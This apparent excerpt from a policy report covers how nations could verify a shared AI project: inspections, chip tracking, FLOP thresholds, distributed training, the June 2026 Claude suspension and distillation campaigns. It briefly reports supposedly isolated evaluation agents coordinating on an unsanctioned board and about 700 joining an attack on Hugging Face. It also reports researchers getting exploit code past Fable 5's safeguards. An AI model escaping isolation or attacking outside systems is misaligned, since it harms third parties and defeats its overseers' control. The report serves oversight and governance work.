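Harack and colleagues, in Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), outline a workable scheme with two main requirements: special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse private data. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya's facility is meant to make this easier because each side needs to trust only its own machines, but someone still has to build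 it and persuade two governments to use it.

Monitoring inside the chip is probably the furthest from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but a meter in the chip that securely counts FLOP would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator who controls the chip's basic software might be able to change the readings.

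A project that started next year would have to begin with physical inspections, interviews and the operator's own records. It could add cable sensors and network devices after trials. It should probably not plan on having trustworthy meters in its first generation of chips.

### Inspectors, staff and confidential evidence

An inspector investigating a claimed cooling fault could ask to see the pumps, which requires no new technology. The repair log should show when they failed, and the supplier should have a record of the replacement parts. Two engineers interviewed separately should agree on which halls were affected. A government could fake all of this, but it would have to involve the maintenance staff as well as the people who ran the secret computing job.

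Large training runs need many skilled people, and a few of them may object to what they are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public reporting programmes, so that staff can report a violation without publishing their employer's other secrets. Whistleblowers are harder to protect when their employer is a government that can arrest them or threaten their relatives, so a lack of reports from such a country would be very weak evidence of compliance.

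Inspectors could also abuse their access by memorising a design or planting a device, so Cankaya's draft suggests that teams include people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. Scher and Thiergart argue that wider physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is true, but wider access shifts some of the risk to the operator, who has to let more foreigners into the building.

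An inspector's findings may also be difficult to share. For example, an inspector might study one member's internal data and conclude that AI is making the member's research much faster. The member might let the inspector report this conclusion but not most of the evidence, because details of how it speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors.

The other members could not check the conclusion themselves, so they would have to rely on the inspector's judgement and independence for the most important part of the argument. They would probably accept the conclusion more readily if they had chosen the inspector together and agreed in advance which findings the host could withhold. A member that disputed it could ask a second inspector to examine the same evidence on site.

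Hashes and secure facilities would help less with estimating how much AI has accelerated research. A facility can report that a rerun matched without revealing the data, but an estimate of acceleration depends on what the evaluator counted and how. MacAskill's test for models that could automate AI research would raise the same difficulty.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other experts, divides the options into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the three-country example, oversight would roughly correspond to inspectors and interviews, proof to hashes and reruns, and infrastructure to monitoring built into the chips or the data centre. The paper says that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing, and it discusses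 how the United States and China could develop them in ways that both trust. Shared trust matters because a device that only one side has tested will not reassure the other, however well it works.

### Whether the job was allowed

Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn a governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, such as "This run used less than 10^26 FLOP". A claim like "This run was for peaceful purposes" is much harder to check, even with a perfect record of the run.

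Suppose the suspected country admits that its 10,000 chips trained a private model on biology data and supplies everything needed to rerun the job. The facility confirms that the declared code, data and starting weights produced the declared result. The hashes would match whether the model was for a drug company or a weapons laboratory, so someone still has to examine the data, test the finished model and decide whether the project's rules allowed the training. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule may fail in its purpose even if everyone obeys it, for example if a model below the FLOP limit turns out to be dangerous.

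The easiest way to avoid such judgements during an inspection is for members to approve a list of models and training jobs beforehand. The facility would then only have to confirm that the job that ran was on the list. This works well for the joint run, but is less useful for a finished model that thousands of officials use, because an approved model can still answer a forbidden request.

Cankaya's draft proposes that AI systems read the sampled requests inside the facility and report only those that seem to break a rule. A related proposal limits the AI inspector's answers to "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", so that it reveals very little about the files it reads. Such systems would need to resist text written to mislead them, and they would make mistakes. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are forbidden, and that the AI inspector catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the permitted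 ones. It would report about 1,010 requests, of which about 1,000 would be permitted. Human inspectors would then have to read the reported requests, including any that contained a member's draft laws or military plans, or let the AI decide which ones broke the rules.

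## Finding chips and training runs that a member has not declared

The suspected country could keep accurate records at its declared data centre while training its private model in another building. Reruns and power sensors work only where inspectors know there are chips, so the project also has to establish that the country has no undeclared data centre large enough to matter. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains one of the most detailed plans for finding undeclared chips. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which a shared AI project might well want to build, but the project could still use the treaty's rules for finding chips.

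### Gathering the chips into declared sites

The treaty limits both the size of a training run and the size of a group of chips:

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A training run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of models that predate the treaty is banned |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training runs are banned, with a few exceptions |
| The speed or memory of 16 H100 chips | A cluster must be in a declared, monitored site |

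Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could therefore complete a small run that should have had approval without being detected, but a banned run would take years.

Members have 120 days to move every larger cluster into a declared site and file a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. They must update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until somebody destroys them under supervision, so that members cannot pass off working chips as scrap. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters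 may have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

Finding the clusters would take longer than declaring them. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow about two years for the rest. Authorities would compare the declarations with chip sellers' records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with technicians. Because aluminium smelters use as much electricity as large data centres, inspectors might visit every smelter to check that it was still making aluminium.

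If the council approves an inspection of a suspicious site, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year, which is too few for a random search. If one of 1,000 plausible buildings contained a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. The inspectors would need a tip-off or other evidence of where to look.

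### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide the enforcement of such agreements into three tasks:

- Preventing escape: nobody uses the chips in monitored sites to break the rules.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip goes to a monitored site.
- Detecting hidden capacity: authorities find the existing chips that are outside monitored sites.

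They sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the Scher treaty and the schemes by Baker and colleagues and by the Oxford Martin School, under these headings. The proposals focus mostly on preventing escape. Two would ban training above 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP but include no method of finding hidden chips. Four set no threshold because they concentrate on verification methods and leave the rules to others.

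Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls, detecting hidden capacity is the first task to fail. A smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size to confuse it with. Monitoring inside declared sites becomes more expensive but still works, because it covers each chip individually and officials can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. New chips still come from a small number of factories.

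The other two tasks may be easier to improve, so researchers still have reason to work on them. The analysis also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which matters for a shared AI project. Police, tax officials and electricity companies could find most hidden clusters if their government wanted them found, but in the three-country example the government itself is suspected of hiding them.

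### What ownership records and satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* uses the best public figures, which come from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it identified housed only about 3 million (15% of the total). A company's accounts may show that it owns two million chips but not which buildings they are in.

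Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a million H100s in one place could do 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The unaccounted-for chips are very unlikely to be in one place, so a million is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

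The 15% figure probably understates what governments could find. Epoch worked from public sources, looked only for large facilities, and had no power to demand customs records or send anyone inside.

Satellites are most useful for finding sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of this size produces so much heat that it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, yet its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out in satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to identify because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

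The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is weak. It comes from one open-source project, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. But only four sites in the sample were below that size, and the largest drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the classifier would find a site of 6 or 8 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods.

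Electricity records would narrow the search. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. The IAEA carries out more than 2,000 nuclear inspections a year, so inspectors could visit all of these sites, but not the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At any size, some of the steady electricity users would turn out to be paper mills or cryptocurrency mines.

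All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government did try, nobody could fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They say their knowledge of active concealment is very uncertain.

### What a limit of 10^27 FLOP would catch

The size of site that inspectors need to find depends on the limit they are enforcing. At the same speed and utilisation as before, the times are:

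| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP, which MacAskill's treaty uses, looks fairly easy to enforce. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed it, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Inspectors would mainly need to look for sites several times larger, which are the easiest to find.

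But developers can now build leading models with much less compute. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) wrote that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

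A rule with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models, which used at most a tenth of that compute. We can't tell from Kaplan's statement whether the rule would have caught any of the others. A member with 10,000 undeclared chips, roughly the smallest number that satellites reliably find, could do a 10^26 FLOP training run in 289 days and stay well within the rule.

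The disclosure does not mean that anyone with 10,000 chips can match Claude, since a team with less efficient methods than Anthropic's would get a weaker model from the same compute. This is only partly reassuring for a shared project, because engineers on the joint run would learn the project's best methods and could later use them at home.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for regulating large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25, while California's law on frontier models uses 10^26.

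A domestic regulator can lower its compute threshold fairly easily, because companies that operate openly will mostly report what they train. A lower threshold is harder to enforce for an international inspector looking for secret runs. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips becomes a concern, and analysts probably can't distinguish it from a supermarket in satellite images. Members would have to choose between a high threshold that they can check and a lower one that covers more of the models they care about.

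The choice gets worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If a model needs C operations today, one equally good will need this many after t years:

C ÷ 3^t

The requirement falls tenfold in just over two years. A rule designed for sites with 10,000 chips would then have to cover sites with 1,000, even if chips did not improve.

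The Scher treaty restricts research into better training methods to prevent this. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. A shared AI project could hardly do the same, since improving those methods would be much of its work. It could keep its discoveries secret from outsiders, but every member would know them.

### Could members limit something other than compute?

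OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This would account for better algorithms, at least in that stage, because a model that predicts better has a lower loss however much compute the developer used.

Kaplan objects that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that, in Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 had a loss of 0.902. Yet o3 scored 149 on an index of general ability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

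Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors who work inside the company and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. These would probably be better than a FLOP limit for models that members declare. They would not help inspectors find a secret model, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. Compute is a crude measure of ability, but the chips have to be housed in a building, which inspectors can look for.

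### Training spread over many small sites

A large training run normally needs its chips close together because they exchange data constantly. Newer methods let several sites each train a copy of the model for a while and then combine the results. This reduces the traffic between sites so much that an ordinary internet connection may be able to carry it. An inspector looking for one large building would then miss the training run.

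*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how far such a run could get if no site exceeded the Scher treaty's original limit of 16 H100s, which counted only speed. The simulation assumes a 100-megabit connection at each site and up to 740 days of training.

Training runs today are much shorter than two years, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake a developer who takes too long. Rahman calculates that a run now stops being worthwhile after about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed spending growth and progress in chips and algorithms, a secret run could last much longer before it became outdated.

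The cheapest arrangements in the simulation were:

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in an efficient central run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

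The result in the first row is less alarming than it looks because it depends more on the time allowed than on spreading out the work. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a single site with 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years.

At larger scales, spreading the work out becomes very wasteful. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. An efficient central run could match the model from the 10^26 FLOP run in the last row with about a fifth of the compute. The distributed run would also need about 75,000 chips, while about 3,900 chips in one building could do 10^26 FLOP in the same 740 days at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier.

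For a shared AI project, a medium-sized hidden data centre seems a bigger worry than thousands of tiny ones. A government that could keep 4,706 sites secret could presumably keep one secret, and the single site would need far fewer people. Using many small sites makes more sense for a private group that can't conceal a data centre from its own government.

The simulated figures for large runs are also uncertain. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulation extends them to up to 250 times as many. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level at which the Scher treaty's ban begins. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that every site finishes its work on time. But these methods may improve, as large companies such as Google are working on them.

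Rahman rates six possible responses:

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | No |
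| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

The memory limit would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory on AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Most existing rules count only processing speed, although memory determines how large a model a small site can train. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a 10^25-operation training run by about half and require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The Scher treaty now includes the memory limit in its definition of a cluster.

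None of the six rates better than medium against a state. They may work better together, since each extra site needs staff who might talk, and an inspector who finds one site may find evidence of the others there. Rahman also suggests looking for the purchases. A private company would struggle to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of spending on AI hardware in its accounts, though a government could more easily hide it in a secret budget.

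### Smuggled chips and location checks

A register based on sales records will miss chips that changed hands illegally. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The upper figure is more than four times the total capacity of the Chinese clusters in the October 2025 count that Abecassis and colleagues used. The estimate's tenfold range makes it a poor basis for deciding whether a country's register is complete.

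The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, and someone would have to gather them before using them to train a large model. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that authorities watch the repair trade and informal dealers as well as the border.

The United States may also start paying for information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people for reporting violations of chip export law and give them a way to report anonymously. Members introduced it in both houses of Congress in 2025, and the Senate had passed it by May 2026, according to Rahman. It would still need to pass the House of Representatives and get the president's signature. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, which the bill does not cover.

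Location checks could show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The result might confirm that a chip is in Abu Dhabi rather than Shanghai, but it would not identify the building or the workload.

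Missing replies would also be useful. One chip that stops responding has probably failed, but 10,000 that stop in the same week would justify a visit.

Most chips in use cannot do this. Rahman says that owners can't add the feature to existing chips unless suitable built-in software is already there, so the gap will last until today's chips are retired. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could also decline an update, and on-chip controls that would stand up to a capable state are still years away. G42's system for verifying the location of its American chips may provide some experience sooner, but G42 has a reason to cooperate because it wants to keep buying chips.

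### Tracking new chips from the factory

The best reason to think verification can work is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A secret factory for frontier chips is not realistic at present, so although a country can hide a data centre, it has to fill it with chips made in a known factory.

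The Scher treaty would require tracking each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale until it was installed in a declared site. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then leaving. MIRI, the research institute behind the draft, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter and detect developers in countries that refused to join.

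If this worked, authorities would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, the hidden stock could not grow, and chips usually last only a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is technically feasible today for this reason, though they leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles. China's own chip industry complicates tracking, because the foreign companies that supply everyone else do not control it.

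Scher and colleagues reply that tracking new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, however small their share of the world total becomes. Algorithms may also improve faster than old chips wear out. If a quarter of the hidden chips failed each year while the compute needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds, the remaining chips could train that model in less than half the time needed a year earlier.

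Factory records could show that chips were missing from a country's declaration even if satellites couldn't find them. In the three-country example, suppose manufacturers had delivered 130,000 chips to the suspected country and it had declared 100,000. Its partners could ask about the other 30,000 without knowing where they were, much as nuclear inspectors can ask about missing uranium. The government might produce them, show that it had sold them or admit that it could not account for them. The comparison would miss chips that reached the country through foreign dealers and any that it bought before the records began.

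## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models: an access rule that could not be checked in time

Undeclared chips have a physical location, but a person who uses a model through an API gives the operator only an account, a payment and a stream of requests. The operator's ability to enforce a rule on who may use the model depends on what it can learn from these. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest Claude models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

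### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

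The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

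The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) relays the administration's complaint that the company had failed to respond seriously.

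The order arose from a concern about a few countries' intelligence services, but it barred more than nine-tenths of the world's population. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Even a check that was 99.9% accurate would have misjudged 200,000 people out of 200 million, and the order allowed no errors.

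The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A shared AI project could avoid this argument by stating in its charter that answering a person's request counts as giving that person access.

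### What changed before access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The permission covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, but Americans at unlisted companies still could not use the model. The government had in effect replaced a rule about nationality with one about organisations, which Anthropic could apply by comparing its accounts with the list.

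Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and fix them
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

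Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

None of these changes helped Anthropic identify foreigners. The government wanted to stop the model from giving certain answers, and Leicht argues that the government used export controls because they were the strongest power available at short notice. A project that wants to prevent dangerous answers should restrict them directly, because a nationality rule still lets citizens with bad intentions ask for them.

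### What an operator can know about a user

Suppose the three countries in the earlier example finish their joint model and host it in one of them. A transport ministry official in another sends it a request. Depending on the rule, the host may need to know who she is, whom she works for, where she is, what she wants the answer for and who else will see it.

A user's login and perhaps a copy of her passport are evidence of her identity. But the passport only shows who opened the account, and a colleague may be using that account. Often software sends the requests and nobody logs in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies build models into internal tools, customer services and automated agents, all of which send requests on other people's behalf.

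The customer organisation is easier to identify because it signs a contract, pays bills and can name an administrator. The operator can check its registration and ask who owns it. These records can still be misleading if the customer is a front for someone else or resells its access. Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so one of those companies may know more about a customer than Anthropic does.

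The operator can estimate a user's location from the network address, but the address shows where the connection enters the internet, which may be at a company server in another country. The billing address may be that of a head office. Location checks would therefore flag an official on a work trip as an intruder and miss an intruder using a computer inside the ministry.

Purpose is even harder to verify, because the owner of a piece of software and a criminal could use identical words to ask a model to find flaws in it. Anthropic deals with this by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This reduces the danger but does not establish what anyone intended, and it requires automated systems to read members' requests.

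The host can't see what happens to an answer after sending it, so checking a rule against passing answers on would depend on the ministry's own records.

### Which access rules a consortium could audit

| Rule based on | Example | What an auditor could check | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The order of 12 June | Employers' staff records | People using shared accounts or automated tools |
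| Country | Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China | Contracts, payments and network addresses | Resellers and connections through other countries |
| Organisation | The list of 26 June | Accounts and contracts, compared with a list | What staff do with the answers |
| Use | Fable 5's blocks on cyberattacks | Samples of requests and tests of the filter | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work |

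A rule based on organisations is the easiest to audit. Each member would nominate ministries, universities and companies, and the project would share the list with all members. An auditor could pick accounts at random and ask each organisation to produce the employee responsible and a record of what that person was working on. If 1% of a member's 50,000 accounts were used by unauthorised people, an auditor who checked 300 accounts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If there were only ten such accounts, the chance would be about 6%.

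A nationality rule also becomes manageable when only a few people have access. Employers normally know their staff's citizenship, and the countries behind Urenco already restrict their most sensitive centrifuge information by citizenship. A project could therefore limit its riskiest model to a few hundred named people and leave nationality out of the rules for everything else.

A rule restricting access by country adds little if the project already has a list of approved organisations. Use rules are still necessary, because an approved organisation can do something forbidden. To check compliance with use rules, an auditor could send the model a secret set of forbidden requests and count how many it answered. This would test the host's filter thoroughly, but would not show whether members were trying to get around it.

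The charter should also say how long operators have to apply a new rule and which records will count as proof. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to keep records of when they suspended access and what they used instead. An auditor would need the same records from every organisation that had connected the model to its own software.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Access rules can also fail when users look legitimate. Distillation needs only a large number of requests and their answers. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models in this way, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

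Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

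Anthropic published larger numbers in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises. The table combines them with the June accusation:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (millions) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 | 1,640,000 |
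| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 | 20,000 |

In the June accusation, each Alibaba account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore have stopped the copying only if it was low enough to annoy genuine customers. Instead, the operator has to recognise that thousands of accounts are working together.

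The two Alibaba figures also suggest that such a campaign is hard to measure. Even if the 151 million exchanges include all 28.8 million from the first period, another 122 million remain. Either the pace of copying more than tripled after 5 June, or Anthropic missed much of it in its first count.

The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies, including all those above except Xiaomi. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. OpenAI accused Moonshot later that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

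The companies have mostly not replied. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted in February that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused that month had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in June.

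China's Ministry of Commerce has answered for them in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It rejected the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence," accused the United States of a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain their quality.

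Moonshot's K3 model is a good test of that last argument. A White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). When K3 came out on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days because of the suspension. This was enough time to collect answers, since Anthropic says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. But it left little time to train on them, so Fable 5 probably contributed at most to the last stages of K3's training.

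Outsiders can't settle such disputes because the accuser holds the logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly persuasive if true, but Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the companies' models.

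A shared AI project would need an inspector who could examine the host's logs and hear the accused member's explanation. The host would also have to keep the logs long enough for the inspector to use them. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse. The first Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so a host with a 30-day limit would have deleted the earliest requests before the campaign ended. The project could require the host to keep hashes and sealed copies for a year, though members would rightly worry about so many of their requests being stored in one place.

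Members could copy the joint model more easily than these companies allegedly copied Claude, because they would not need fraudulent accounts. If 50,000 officials in one country each sent 26 requests a day, the total would be 1.3 million, twice the daily rate in the first Alibaba accusation. A copying campaign at the alleged Alibaba rate could therefore replace half of the country's normal traffic without changing the total. To detect it, the host would have to inspect the content of the requests. Otherwise, it would have to accept that members with heavy use could probably copy some of the model's abilities.

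It could still make copying less productive. In October Anthropic reported early results in which new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These figures are the company's own. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

### Breaches that the operator does not know about

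An honest operator can also give inspectors false information. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The independent evaluator METR found in August that the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an inspector had asked beforehand whether the agents were isolated, OpenAI's staff would presumably have believed they were and said so.

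A signed declaration would have recorded only what the staff believed. Inspectors should therefore test important claims about separation themselves, for example by trying to send a harmless message between two systems that are supposed to be disconnected. They should repeat the test after major changes, because the agents may find a connection that the engineers overlooked.

Members could also break access rules by accident. Some companies' software automatically adopts the newest version of a model, so staff may start using a restricted one without anyone deciding to. An AI agent with permission to use the joint model might also pass its answers to a contractor's agent that lacks permission. As with other compliance problems, members should be able to report such mistakes without penalty, or they would have a reason not to look for them.

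### Checking that the host will keep the model available

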